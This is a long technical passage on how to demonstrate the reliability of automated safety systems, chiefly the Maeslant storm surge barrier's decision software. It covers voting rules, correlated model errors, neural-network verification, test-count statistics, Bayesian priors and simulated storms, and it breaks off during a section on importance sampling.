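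LeClair and colleagues also use a *risk ratio*, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. If 100 collisions would happen without the system, and with it 10 still happen and it causes one more, the ratio is 0.11. That is a large improvement, but the extra collision kills people who would otherwise have been safe, and it counts the same as any other in the ratio, which is a good reason to set a separate limit for collisions the system causes. The team's test flights totaled only 61.3 hours, far too few to confirm a rate of one in a thousand hours, and the team considers large numbers of random simulations necessary.

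Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Hobbs and Li present it as a transparent monitor of the pilot, a component whose workings nobody can fully inspect. A neural network could in principle take the pilot's place, but the monitor's timing relies on human habits. A network that routinely pulled up later than people do would constantly trigger the monitor.

The ranking needs to change for the barrier. A conscious pilot can often still recover if Auto GCAS doesn't act, but if the barrier's computer doesn't act during a storm, the supervising team has to notice the error and close the gates in time.

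### The arithmetic of voting

With several channels, designers can choose how many must agree before the system acts. Let m be the chance that one channel misses a demand, and s the chance that it calls for action at an opportunity when there is no demand. If the channels fail independently, three common voting rules give these results:

- *One of two*: either channel can trigger the action. Both must miss for a wrong hold, so its chance is m². Either can cause a wrong act, so that chance is about 2s.
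- *Two of two*: both channels must agree. One miss is enough for a wrong hold, with a chance of about 2m, and a wrong act requires two simultaneous errors, with a chance of s².
- *Two of three*: a majority decides. Either error requires at least two of the three channels to be wrong, and there are three possible pairs, so the chances are about 3m² and 3s².

Independence is the weak assumption. A *common-cause failure* disables several channels at once, for example when a broken gauge feeds all of them. Suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of either error, and a tenth of these errors hit all channels together. Each channel then has a 0.1 percent chance of failing with the others and a 0.9 percent chance of failing alone. For one of two, the chance of a miss becomes

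0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108.

The common cause contributes 0.001 of this, or 93 percent. The table compares the rules with and without it:

| Rule | Miss, independent | False act, independent | Miss, 10% common cause | False act, 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| Two of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.89% | 0.11% |
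| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

A second channel that should have made misses a hundred times rarer makes them only nine times rarer. Adding more channels hardly helps, because even ten would all miss together 0.1 percent of the time, ten times as often as BOS's closing target allows. To meet that target with such channels, common causes would have to account for less than 1 percent of the misses.

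The best rule depends on how often each error can occur as well as how much is lost when it does. Suppose, as earlier, that a wrong hold loses 1,000 units and a wrong act loses 10, with 0.1 demands and 705 high tides a year. If 10 percent of errors have a common cause, a single channel loses about 72 units a year, one of two loses 133, two of two loses 9.5 and two of three loses 8.9. One of two comes out worst because it would close the barrier needlessly about 13 times a year, even though it may seem the cautious choice for a city below sea level. Even two of three would close it needlessly almost once a year, so the channels would have to be far better than 99 percent accurate.

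The computer decides whether to reopen the gates only about once a year, and wrongly keeping them closed can destroy the barrier. One of two may well be the better rule for reopening, provided that a single faulty channel can't open the gates while the sea is still high.

### Models trained on similar data fail together

Identical copies of a program give almost no protection against its design errors. At Dhahran, a second Patriot computer running for as long would have looked for the Scud in the same wrong place. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites a review of digital controls in nuclear plants that identifies faults shared by identical copies as the main common-cause concern. The established defence is *design diversity*, which means building the channels in different ways.

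Learned components from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

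For a decision with only two options, such as closing or not closing, two wrong channels always agree. The important figure is therefore how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate it from each model's error rate and the correlation ρ between their errors. If both models have the error rate m, the chance that both are wrong is

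m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With m = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this gives 0.00109, almost the same as with a 10 percent common cause. Gorbett and colleagues measured higher correlations when they tested 15 language models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. Two storm channels with a correlation of 0.26 and an error rate of 1 percent would both miss in 0.27 percent of demands, 27 times as often as independent channels.

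Pairing models from different families hardly reduced shared errors in their experiment, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims, and slightly increased them with another type of classifier. But the models made so many errors that chance alone explained about half of the overlap. At an error rate of 1 percent, correlation would explain nearly all of it, so diversity should matter more for a barrier, if the measured correlations apply to such rare errors. Larger panels are no easy solution either, since Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

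They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, which is useful when real demands are rare. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as that the water will pass 3 metres and that it won't. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. Depending on the models and how they were read, this exposed 5 to 78 percent of the shared errors. It can't expose the rest, because two models that consistently deny a coming flood don't contradict themselves.

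These experiments used language models, but the problem is more general. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that models make similar errors when they use similar algorithms or share input data. Any two networks for the Maeslant barrier would learn from the same few severe storms and probably use the same wind forecast. It would be better to pair a network with a plain water gauge or a hydrodynamic model, which calculates the surge from physical laws. Even the hydrodynamic model would share the network's errors if both received the same wrong wind forecast.

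### What a proof about a network covers

Engineers can prove some properties of a neural network, typically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. Unlike a test, such a proof covers infinitely many inputs.

A common method calculates limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y and replaces any negative result with zero. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, the neuron's output must be between 1 and 4. The method uses these limits to calculate the limits for the next layer, and continues until it reaches the final output. The limits get wider than necessary because the calculation partly ignores how the neurons depend on one another. If they become too wide to prove the condition, the program splits the input range into smaller pieces and tries again on each.

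The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters set by training. Researchers wrote ten properties for them. One could be that a network never advises carrying on when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, programs had 116 seconds for each check.

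The largest network in that competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the properties checked for it covered only small changes to the pixels of particular photographs, while an ACAS Xu property can cover a whole range of encounters between aircraft. For text, the programs checked a classifier with 4,000 parameters that receives its input from a language model, but they did not check the language model itself.

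The checking programs also make mistakes. Under the competition's stricter scoring, three of the seven programs gave a wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample a total of 62 times. One program that samples inputs instead of calculating limits was responsible for 55 of these. Some counterexamples broke the property on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently, so a proof may depend on the hardware. As a long-term goal, Kaulen and colleagues propose requiring the programs to produce proofs that a separate checker can confirm.

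The claim that the network recognises every dangerous storm is hard to prove this way because engineers would first have to define which inputs are dangerous storms. The input may contain thousands of wind and pressure readings, and no known formula separates the dangerous combinations from the rest. If engineers had one, they could use it instead of the network. ACAS Xu was easier because its five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, and engineers had trained the networks to reproduce a table that already contained the right advice.

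Narrower properties can still be useful. Engineers could try to prove that a network never switches from closing to holding when the measured sea level rises and everything else stays the same. They could also prove that its forecast always stays within, say, 50 centimetres of the result of a simple physical formula. This bound would limit the damage from an absurd forecast, but it would also prevent the network from correcting the formula by more than 50 centimetres.

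One of the competition's benchmarks describes complicated inputs with a few numbers. In it, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. A second network generates the camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings, and the programs check the two networks as one. Engineers could similarly generate storms from their track, speed and central pressure, and prove that the network responds correctly to all of them. The proof would not cover storms that the generator can't produce.

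### What the standards say about AI

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), published in January 2024, is the main guidance on AI in safety systems from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for designing safety functions. A network that helps decide when to close the barrier would fall under the first use. The document is a technical report, which gives advice and imposes no requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains in *ISO/IEC TR 5469*.

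Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add them. The first part contains requirements, the second guidance and the third examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, the specification applies to all AI technologies, gives specific details on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part on 11 April 2026.

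Some industries have their own rules. ISO (2024) published a specification for AI in road vehicles, PAS 8800, which builds on the car safety standard ISO 26262. *GURU* describes aviation guidance that requires independent verification during a learned component's development, and a joint American and European standard that is still in preparation. The US nuclear regulator is more conservative and expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. A barrier designed on that principle would rely on its hydrodynamic model for the forecast and use a network, at most, to produce a second forecast for comparison.

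## Work out how many tests the target requires

When engineers can't prove that a component decides correctly, they have to test it, and a short formula gives the number of tests they need. A system with a PFD of p passes one realistic test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the PFD is 1/100, the system has a 90 percent chance of passing ten tests in a row, so ten passes are very weak evidence that the PFD is any lower. The chance of passing 299 in a row is just under 5 percent. An engineer who observes 299 passes in a row can conclude that either the PFD is below 1/100 or something fairly unlikely has happened.

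Statisticians call this 95 percent *confidence*. To show with confidence C that the PFD is below p, engineers need enough successes to make (1 − p)ⁿ no larger than 1 − C, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. At 95 percent confidence, n is roughly 3/p. This doesn't mean that the PFD has a 95 percent chance of being below p, since that also depends on how plausible a low PFD was before the tests.

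If one test fails, the others can still support the claim, but engineers need more of them. The condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C,

where the left side is the probability of at most one failure. At 95 percent confidence, the required numbers are:

| PFD to be shown | Tests, no failure | Tests, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻¹ | 29 | 46 |
| below 10⁻² | 299 | 473 |
| below 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,742 |
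| below 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| below 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 474,385 |

The last two rows correspond to BOS's targets for closing and reopening the barrier. One failure raises the number of tests required by almost 60 percent if the engineers don't change the system. If they repair the fault, they have a new system and must start counting again.

They also have to decide before the first test whether to allow a failure. Suppose they plan 299 tests, see one failure, and only then extend the series to 473. A system with a PFD of 1/100 then has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5 percent to 7.6 percent.

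Deciding from the start to allow one failure requires more tests but makes it less likely that a good system is rejected. A system with a PFD of 1/1,000, ten times better than a target of 1/100, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 tests. If the engineers plan 473 tests and allow one failure, they have only an 8 percent chance of rejecting this system.

### The barrier's record is too short

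Closing the Maeslant barrier 299 times just to test it would be impractical. A closure costs the port €10 million a day, according to Dutch News' *Rotterdam's massive storm surge barrier passes its annual test* (2023). If each test took a full day, 299 tests would cost about €3 billion, more than four times as much as the barrier itself. Waiting for storms would be cheaper, but with one storm requiring a closure every 16 years, it would take almost 4,800 years.

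The barrier has closed successfully in three storms, in November 2007, January 2018 and December 2023. Three successes give an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63,

so at 95 percent confidence they show only that the barrier fails in fewer than 63 percent of storms. Even that may be generous. Dutch Water Sector reports that in 2018 Rijkswaterstaat lowered the closing level to 2.6 metres to test the barrier in a storm. Dutch News gives 2.65 metres for both 2007 and 2018. If only the closure at the normal level counts as a demand, the record contains one success and the limit is 95 percent.

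Counting trial closures lowers the upper limit on the failure probability. NL Times' *Maeslant barrier ready for storm season* (2013) reported that the trial that year went well, and the barrier also passed in 2023. There seem to be no reports of a failed yearly trial, but there is no complete public list of results. If the barrier had one trial a year from 1998 to 2025 and passed all 28, it has 31 successes including the storms, and the upper limit falls to 9.2 percent. That is still about nine times the legal limit of 1/100.

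A record this short can't settle even large disagreements about the PFD. Mooyaart reports that a 2003 reanalysis by NRG put the barrier's PFD at about 1/10, not the 1/1,000 its designers had aimed for. With one trial a year, the barrier would have had about five trials by then. The chance of passing all five is 59 percent if the PFD is 1/10 and 99.5 percent if it is 1/1,000. Five successes would therefore have favoured the designers' figure only slightly, although the two figures differed by a factor of a hundred.

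The gap arose because the designers had estimated one failure probability for all the software tasks together, while NRG estimated one for each task. NRG's lowest figure for a single task was higher than the designers' figure for all of them. The designers had also assumed a better safety organisation than Rijkswaterstaat had.

Garmin's Autoland, which lands a small aircraft when the pilot can't, has an even shorter record. American regulators certified it in 2020. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports its first confirmed use in service, in a Beechcraft King Air that landed near Denver on 20 December 2025. One success shows with 95 percent confidence only that Autoland fails in fewer than 95 percent of emergencies. That falls short of the claim by Blackhawk Aerospace, which had installed the aircraft's system in February 2025, that the landing had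 moved the technology from theoretical to proven, as reported by King Air Magazine.

That landing may not have been a demand. Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the system activated itself after the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet. Both pilots were conscious and let it continue because the flying conditions were complex. Autoland had still not faced a demand if the term means that nobody on board can fly the aircraft, but it had if the term includes a loss of pressure that could soon make the pilots faint.

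### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't demonstrate the most extreme targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must fail less than once in a billion hours, a common target for critical aircraft systems. For a system that runs continuously, the zero-failure rule becomes

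T = −ln(1 − C) / λ,

where λ is the highest acceptable failure rate and T is the necessary time without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, T is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running side by side would still need 340 years.

With design diversity, each program needs much less testing if the programs fail independently. But Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, because engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, and those joint failures are as rare as the failure they are trying to rule out.

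Littlewood and Strigini found in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone with no strong opinion beforehand who sees a system run without failure should give it only about a one-half chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After 31 successful closures, for example, there would be roughly even odds that the next 31 all succeed. They also examined other kinds of evidence, including proofs, good development methods and experience with similar systems, and concluded that none of it could justify confidence in such extreme targets.

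Both papers are about what people can demonstrate, and a program may well fail less than once in a billion hours without anyone being able to show it. The barrier's targets are also far less extreme than that. If engineers can run BOS on simulated storms, 29,956 tests are feasible, and the main difficulty is making the storms realistic enough.

### Adding what engineers already believe

The zero-failure rule uses only the test results and ignores everything else that engineers know about a system. In a Bayesian assessment, they first express their beliefs about the PFD as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then update it with the results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the standard formula for the confidence that the PFD is at most b:

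P(PFD ≤ b, given n successes) = P(PFD ≤ b and n successes) / P(n successes).

One convenient family of priors sets the probability that the PFD is above x at (1 − x)ᵏ. After n successes, this becomes (1 − x)ᵏ⁺ⁿ, so the prior has the same effect as k successful tests. With k = 1, every PFD between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing. Showing a PFD below 1/100 then takes 298 tests, one fewer than under the zero-failure rule. This prior also gives Littlewood and Strigini's even odds, because the chance that the next m tests all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is 51 percent when n and m are both 31.

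A more optimistic engineer might choose k = 99, which makes the average PFD 1/100. Before any test, that engineer is 63 percent confident that the PFD is at most 1/100. The barrier's 31 presumed successes raise this to 73 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes 200 tests instead of 299. The reduction of 99 tests comes entirely from the prior, which the engineer has to justify with other evidence, such as proofs or experience with similar equipment.

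A poorly justified prior can easily outweigh the tests. Someone who trusted the designers' figure of 1/1,000 and chose k = 999 would have been more than 99.99 percent confident, before the barrier had ever closed, that it met the limit of 1/100. NRG later estimated a failure probability ten times that limit. Mooyaart reports that the barrier's managers still struggle to meet the limit.

### Taking the worst defensible prior

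Few engineers could justify the exact shape of such a distribution. They may be able to justify only a single claim, such as being 90 percent sure that the PFD is at most 1/1,000. Many priors fit this claim, and they lead to different conclusions. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, uses whichever of these priors gives the least support for the system.

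Let θ be the probability that the PFD is at most some low value ε, and suppose the engineers want to show that it is at most b, which is higher than ε. The worst prior puts the whole probability θ at exactly ε, because among the low values this one makes a run of successes least likely. It puts the rest, 1 − θ, just above b, because among the unacceptable values these are the most likely to pass every test. After n successes, the confidence that the PFD is at most b is therefore at least

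θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9, ε = 1/1,000 and b = 1/100, confidence starts at 90 percent and rises to 92.3 percent after 31 successes. It reaches 95 percent after 83 successes, whereas the zero-failure rule requires 299 tests.

The engineers' initial claim has to be stricter than the one they want to show. If they can say only that they are 90 percent sure the PFD is at most 1/100, then ε equals b, and their confidence stays at 90 percent after any number of successes. This is because, in the worst case, the PFD is either exactly 1/100 or very slightly higher, and tests can't distinguish the two.

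The result also depends on what the engineers want to know. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will keep operating without a failure. For the barrier, the corresponding figure is the chance that it fails at the next demand. If the engineers are again 90 percent confident that the PFD is at most 1/1,000, this chance could be as high as 10 percent before any tests, but is at most 0.22 percent after 31 successful ones.

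That is a big improvement, considering that the confidence in a PFD below 1/100 rose by only 2.3 percentage points. The 31 successes make very high PFDs implausible but can't rule out one just above 1/100, which would break the legal limit but add little to the flood risk. The chance of failure at the next demand is more useful for calculating expected floods, while an inspector checking the legal limit needs the confidence that the PFD is below 1/100.

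The method is conservative only about what the engineers leave unspecified, so the result will be wrong if a belief they stated, such as the 90 percent, is wrong.

### Four ways the count can mislead

The calculations so far assume that the tests match the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of situations the system will meet in use. A trial closure on a calm September weekend matches it poorly. If the barrier never failed in calm weather but failed in 5 percent of storms, it would pass every such trial. According to Waasdorp, the barrier's official reliability analysis assumes that the chance of failing to close doesn't depend on the storm, partly because few storm closures are available to check this.

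Trials also omit part of the decision. Rijkswaterstaat announces the date in June, so no storm forecast triggers the closure. Lowering the closing level for a real storm, as in 2018, is a better test because BOS has to respond to real wind and water. But these storms are still milder than the ones the barrier was built for.

Tests must also be independent, which is hard to achieve with simulations. Suppose engineers turn 30 historical storms into 299 tests by slightly changing the wind in each. If all versions of the same storm succeed or fail together, the engineers have only 30 independent results. The correct limit on the PFD is then 9.5 percent, although they may believe they have shown it is below 1 percent. Repeating exactly the same input is even less useful, because a program that handled it correctly once will normally do so again. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent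 Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extend conservative Bayesian methods to tests that may be correlated.

Another assumption is that somebody notices every failure. If the observers notice only half, a PFD of 1/100 looks like 1/200, and the required number of tests rises from 299 to 598. This correction works only if the observers miss failures at random. If they judge the results by a flawed specification, they can miss the same kind of failure every time. For example, testers who checked BOS's DEW function against its specification would have accepted its failure to respond to a surge that rises fast and falls slowly.

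Observers also need a rule for how to count failures that people repair during the test. If the specialists standing by in November 2007 had restarted a pump and the gates had then closed in time, the closure would count as a success for the barrier and its team, but as a failure for the automatic system. Unless the record mentions such repairs, it can't be used as evidence about the computer alone.

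The last assumption is that the system stays the same. Rijkswaterstaat (2025) plans to replace BesW, the barrier's control system, with new industrial automation by 2030. Once the new software is in place, the 31 presumed successes will still be evidence about the gates but no longer about the whole barrier. Engineers could use the old record to justify a prior for the new system, but they would have to explain why the new software should be at least as good as the old. If they used a neural network and retrained it every year, they would have to justify the prior again after each retraining.

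Equipment also changes even when nobody replaces it. In 2025, two of the six Dutch storm surge barriers did not meet their legal requirements, according to Harold van Waveren in the EenVandaag report, and maintenance was behind schedule. A successful closure in 2007 is therefore weaker evidence about a barrier in 2026 than a recent closure is, even if the software is identical.

### Quiet years limit wrong acts

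A wrong act can happen on any day, so every year without one is evidence that wrong acts are rare. If they occur at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). After T years without one, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/T a year.

The Maeslant barrier has operated for about 29.5 years, and there seem to be no reports of a needless closure. If none occurred, the wrong-act rate is below 0.10 a year, which is about the limit derived earlier of one needless closure in ten years. The record also covers about 20,800 high tides, so the chance of a needless closure is below 1 in 6,900 per tide. That limit is more than 600 times lower than the 9.2 percent limit on the PFD, which comes from the same barrier over the same years.

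If a demand begins at 3.6 metres instead of 3.0, the closure during storm Pia was a wrong act. One wrong act in 29.5 years would raise the upper limit on the rate of wrong acts to 0.16 a year.

Years without a needless action accumulate much faster when many copies of a system are in use. To show that an airbag inflates needlessly less than once in 100,000 years per car, engineers need about 300,000 car-years without a needless inflation. A fleet of a million cars provides these in less than four months, whereas it takes 30 years to show that a single barrier's rate is below 0.1 a year. The fleet's record is convincing only if every needless inflation is reported and all the cars have the same software.

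Most of the barrier's 20,800 tides were also easy. They are good evidence that a fault doesn't make BOS close the gates on a calm day, but weak evidence that BOS can distinguish a moderate storm from a dangerous one. Mooyaart's distribution of sea levels implies that only about five tides in 29.5 years would have peaked between 2.6 and 3.1 metres. Even if BOS correctly kept the gates open at all five, the chance of a needless closure at such a tide could be as high as 45 percent.

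Moderate storms are therefore worth recording in detail even if the barrier stays open. Hart van Nederland's *40 centimeter water boven kade in Vlaardingen* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the water at Vlaardingen, a town between the barrier and Rotterdam, reached 2.37 metres above NAP and stood about 40 centimetres above a quay. The high water suggests that the gates were open, which is correct because the closing level is 3.00 metres at Rotterdam. Flooding on that quay begins at 2.20 metres, so the businesses there might define a demand differently.

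## Create the demands that nature rarely supplies

Storms that require the Maeslant barrier are so rare that engineers have to create most of its tests themselves. They can lower the closing level so that a milder storm triggers a closure, or close the barrier on a fixed date. They can also run the software on past or invented storms, or have a program search for conditions that make it fail. The more artificial methods provide far more tests, but their results depend on how well the engineers have imitated a real storm.

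### A lower closing level

The closures of 2007 and 2018 were trials of this kind. Kroos (2018), in the official storm report *Rapport van de stormvloed van 3 en 4 januari 2018 (SR96)*, explains that Rijkswaterstaat had lowered the level for Rotterdam from 3.00 to 2.60 metres for a single storm closure. The level for Dordrecht stayed at 2.90 metres. The same arrangement had applied the winter before, but no storm triggered it.

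Rijkswaterstaat's *Verslag van de stormvloed van 9 november 2007 (SR88)* (2007) records that the barrier's manager had temporarily lowered the closing level, but doesn't give the new level. Dutch News gives 2.65 metres, which is 5 centimetres too high for 2018 and may be inexact for 2007 too. Press accounts can also overlook such trials altogether. Water News Europe's *World's largest storm surge barrier closes for first time during storm* is about storm Pia, though that was the third storm in which the barrier closed.

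According to Kroos's annex, the sea at Hoek van Holland reaches 2.60 metres about once in two years and 3.00 metres about once in ten. Both frequencies are higher than in Mooyaart's distribution. If Rijkswaterstaat permanently kept the lower level as the closing level, the barrier would close in about 15 storms in 30 years. If it closed successfully all 15 times, that would show with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than 18 percent of such storms, a bound still far above the legal limit of 1 percent. Most of these closures would also be wrong acts under the normal definition, and each would stop shipping.

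In both storms, BOS had to determine when to close the gates, and the gates had to move through wind and waves. The 2007 storm was a severe test. The sea at Hoek van Holland reached 3.16 metres, the second-highest level since measurements began in 1864. The gates began to close at 23:06 and began to reopen at 19:25 the next day, after staying shut through two high tides. The 2018 storm was much milder, peaking at 2.50 metres, a level the sea reaches about 83 times a century.

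The 2018 closure was also late, because BOS decided to close later than planned. The gates left their docks at 14:41 and were out in the river by about 15:10, but the sea had peaked at 15:00, so the barrier was still closing when the high water passed it. Kroos doesn't explain the delay. The trial may have contributed, because at moderate river discharge the barrier closes once the sea reaches 2 metres. A surge that peaks at 2.5 metres reaches that level shortly before its peak, whereas a larger one would leave more time to close.

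The engineers therefore need to decide before a trial whether a late closure counts as a success. If the late closure in 2018 counts as a failure, the barrier's presumed record becomes 30 successes and one failure, and the upper limit on its PFD rises from 9.2 to 14.4 percent.

The record also mixes different versions of the equipment. Engineers renovated the control system between 2009 and 2012, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2019), a letter to parliament. In 2014 it turned out that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate the renovated system's reliability. The 2007 closure can't provide that evidence, because it tested the system before the renovation.

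Changing the closing level can introduce an error. Somebody has to restore the normal level afterwards, and mistyping it as 3.60 metres could leave the gates open in the next dangerous storm.

### Trials on a fixed date

According to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, staff test the barrier every month and close it once a year. The yearly closure is before the storm season, so that staff can repair any faults it reveals. It exercises the pumps, doors, gates and locomobiles, but there is no storm for BOS to detect.

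In calm weather, engineers can add faults on purpose because they have time to step in if the system handles them badly. They could switch off some pumps, disconnect a water gauge, or withhold the harbour's confirmation that shipping has stopped. A trial with broken pumps might have revealed that BesW can switch on more pumps than the electricity budget allows, a problem researchers found only by modelling the software.

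Each closure also puts the barrier at some risk. *Storm Surge Clusters, Multi-Peak Storms and Their Effect* (Bakker, Rovers and Mooyaart, 2025) points out that a successful closure makes the next one more likely to succeed, because it shows that the barrier probably has no hidden faults, but that it can also cause damage. The gates can oscillate as they sink or rise, land roughly on the sill and strain the machinery that drives them. Repairs can take several weeks, or even a year. If a September trial caused damage that took all winter to repair, there would be roughly a one in ten chance of a storm above the closing level before the repair was finished.

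### Replaying past storms

A replay runs the software on the measurements and forecasts from an old storm. It costs the port nothing, and engineers can repeat it after every change to the program. Accurate water levels for Hoek van Holland go back to 1888. After correction for sea level rise, the record includes ten storms above 3 metres, whereas the barrier has closed once at its normal level since it opened.

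A replay could test how BOS responds when forecasts waver near the closing level, as the official forecast did before the 2018 storm closure. In the two days before that closure, the forecast for Rotterdam was 2.56 metres, then 2.79, 2.74, 2.62, 2.66 and 2.72. With a closing level of 2.60, the forecast crossed it once and stayed above. With the 2.65 that Dutch News reported, it would have crossed three times. BOS makes its own forecasts, but these can waver in the same way, and engineers could check whether it would send the team home when the forecast fell below the closing level and call it back a few hours later.

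A fair replay must give the program only what was known at the time. No modern forecasts exist for the storms of 1916 or 1953, so engineers would have to reconstruct those forecasts without using knowledge of what the storms did. Newer records can also have gaps. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing could obtain only a small part of the log files for the barriers' lower-level control systems, and warned that engineers need these files to analyse reliability.

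Closing the barrier also distorts the records. In 2007 the forecast for Hoek van Holland, which assumed open gates, was 2.90 metres, but the sea reached 3.16. Rijkswaterstaat attributes the excess to water piling up against the closed gates. If the same happened during storm Pia, the close match between forecast and measurement on the seaward side was partly luck, and the sea would have been lower with the gates open. Engineers would have to estimate and remove this effect before replaying these storms.

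### Six thousand years of synthetic weather

Records can't answer some questions because the event has never happened. Van den Brink and de Goederen (2017), in *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier*, wanted to know how often the barrier would have to close twice within a month, because the first closure might damage it and the second storm might arrive before it was repaired. But none of the ten storms with water levels above 3 metres since 1888 came within a year of another.

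They therefore used simulated weather that could have happened. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts regularly runs a model of the atmosphere and ocean many times from slightly different starting conditions, up to seven months ahead. After the first month, these runs have little in common with one another or with the actual weather. Van den Brink and de Goederen dropped that month from each run and joined the remaining half-years in pairs to make full years. This gave them 6,282 years of weather from more than 12,500 runs starting between 1981 and 2015.

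A second model used the wind and air pressure to calculate the water level at Hoek van Holland. To estimate the level at Rotterdam, the researchers added the effect of the river:

level at Rotterdam − level at Hoek van Holland = 0.0000408 × (Q − 1,750),

where Q is the Rhine's discharge at Lobith in cubic metres per second and the levels are in metres. At a discharge of 6,000, the river adds 17 centimetres. They took the discharges from randomly chosen years of the twentieth century, but kept the season the same. The highest surge in the set reached 4.29 metres at Hoek van Holland, on an imaginary 21 January 1988. The highest real one, in 1953, reached 3.85.

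If closures happened independently, once in ten years, about one in 120 would be followed by another within a month, or one double closure in 1,200 years. (Van den Brink and de Goederen write "once in 120 years", but 120 is the number of closures, not years.) In the synthetic weather, double closures were about eight times as frequent, once in 150 years, because storms tend to cluster. In October 2026, for example, the storms Austen and Boelo hit the Netherlands on the same weekend, as EenVandaag reported.

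Even 6,282 years of synthetic water levels contained too few double closures to count reliably. The researchers instead counted pairs of storms above 2.5 metres and extrapolated to 3.0 metres. Their result is uncertain by more than a factor of two, mainly because they had to adjust the synthetic levels to match the real record. A larger synthetic set would not remove this uncertainty, because the real record covers only about 130 years.

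Bakker and colleagues used a method that needs less computation. They fitted statistical distributions to 143 storm peaks measured over 65 years, then drew 100,000 new peaks from them, equivalent to about 45,000 years of storms. This set is longer but contains less new information, because the height and timing of each new peak follow patterns in the 143 measured peaks. The researchers warn that their results depend strongly on the assumptions, the choice of model and the data.

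Both studies estimated how often storms would come, but neither ran BOS. Running it would be a natural next step, since 6,282 years of weather, at one demand every ten years, contain roughly 630 demands. If BOS decided correctly in all of them, engineers could claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.5 percent of such storms. Demonstrating its target of 10⁻⁴ in the same way would take around 300,000 years of weather.

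### The cost of plain simulation

To estimate how often a system fails, and not only that it fails less often than some limit, engineers have to observe failures. In *plain simulation*, they draw situations at random with their real frequencies, run the system on each and count the failures. With n runs and a failure probability of p, the typical relative error of the estimate is

√((1 − p) / (n × p)).

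If p is 10⁻⁴, estimating it with an error of 10 percent requires about a million runs, which produce around 100 failures. If p is 10⁻⁵, it requires ten million runs.

BOS manages a closure over most of a day, so simulating a million storms in real time on one computer would take about 2,700 years. Engineers therefore have to speed up its clock or run many copies, and both can hide faults. If they restart the program before each storm, they will never see an error that builds up over days. For example, rebooting a Patriot battery before each simulated Scud would have hidden the timing error that grew while the battery ran.

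### Making failures more common

*Importance sampling* saves runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting for this in the calculation. Let p(x) be the real probability of situation x and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The estimate of the failure probability is

(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in run i and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x), so a situation that is simulated ten times too often counts a tenth as much.

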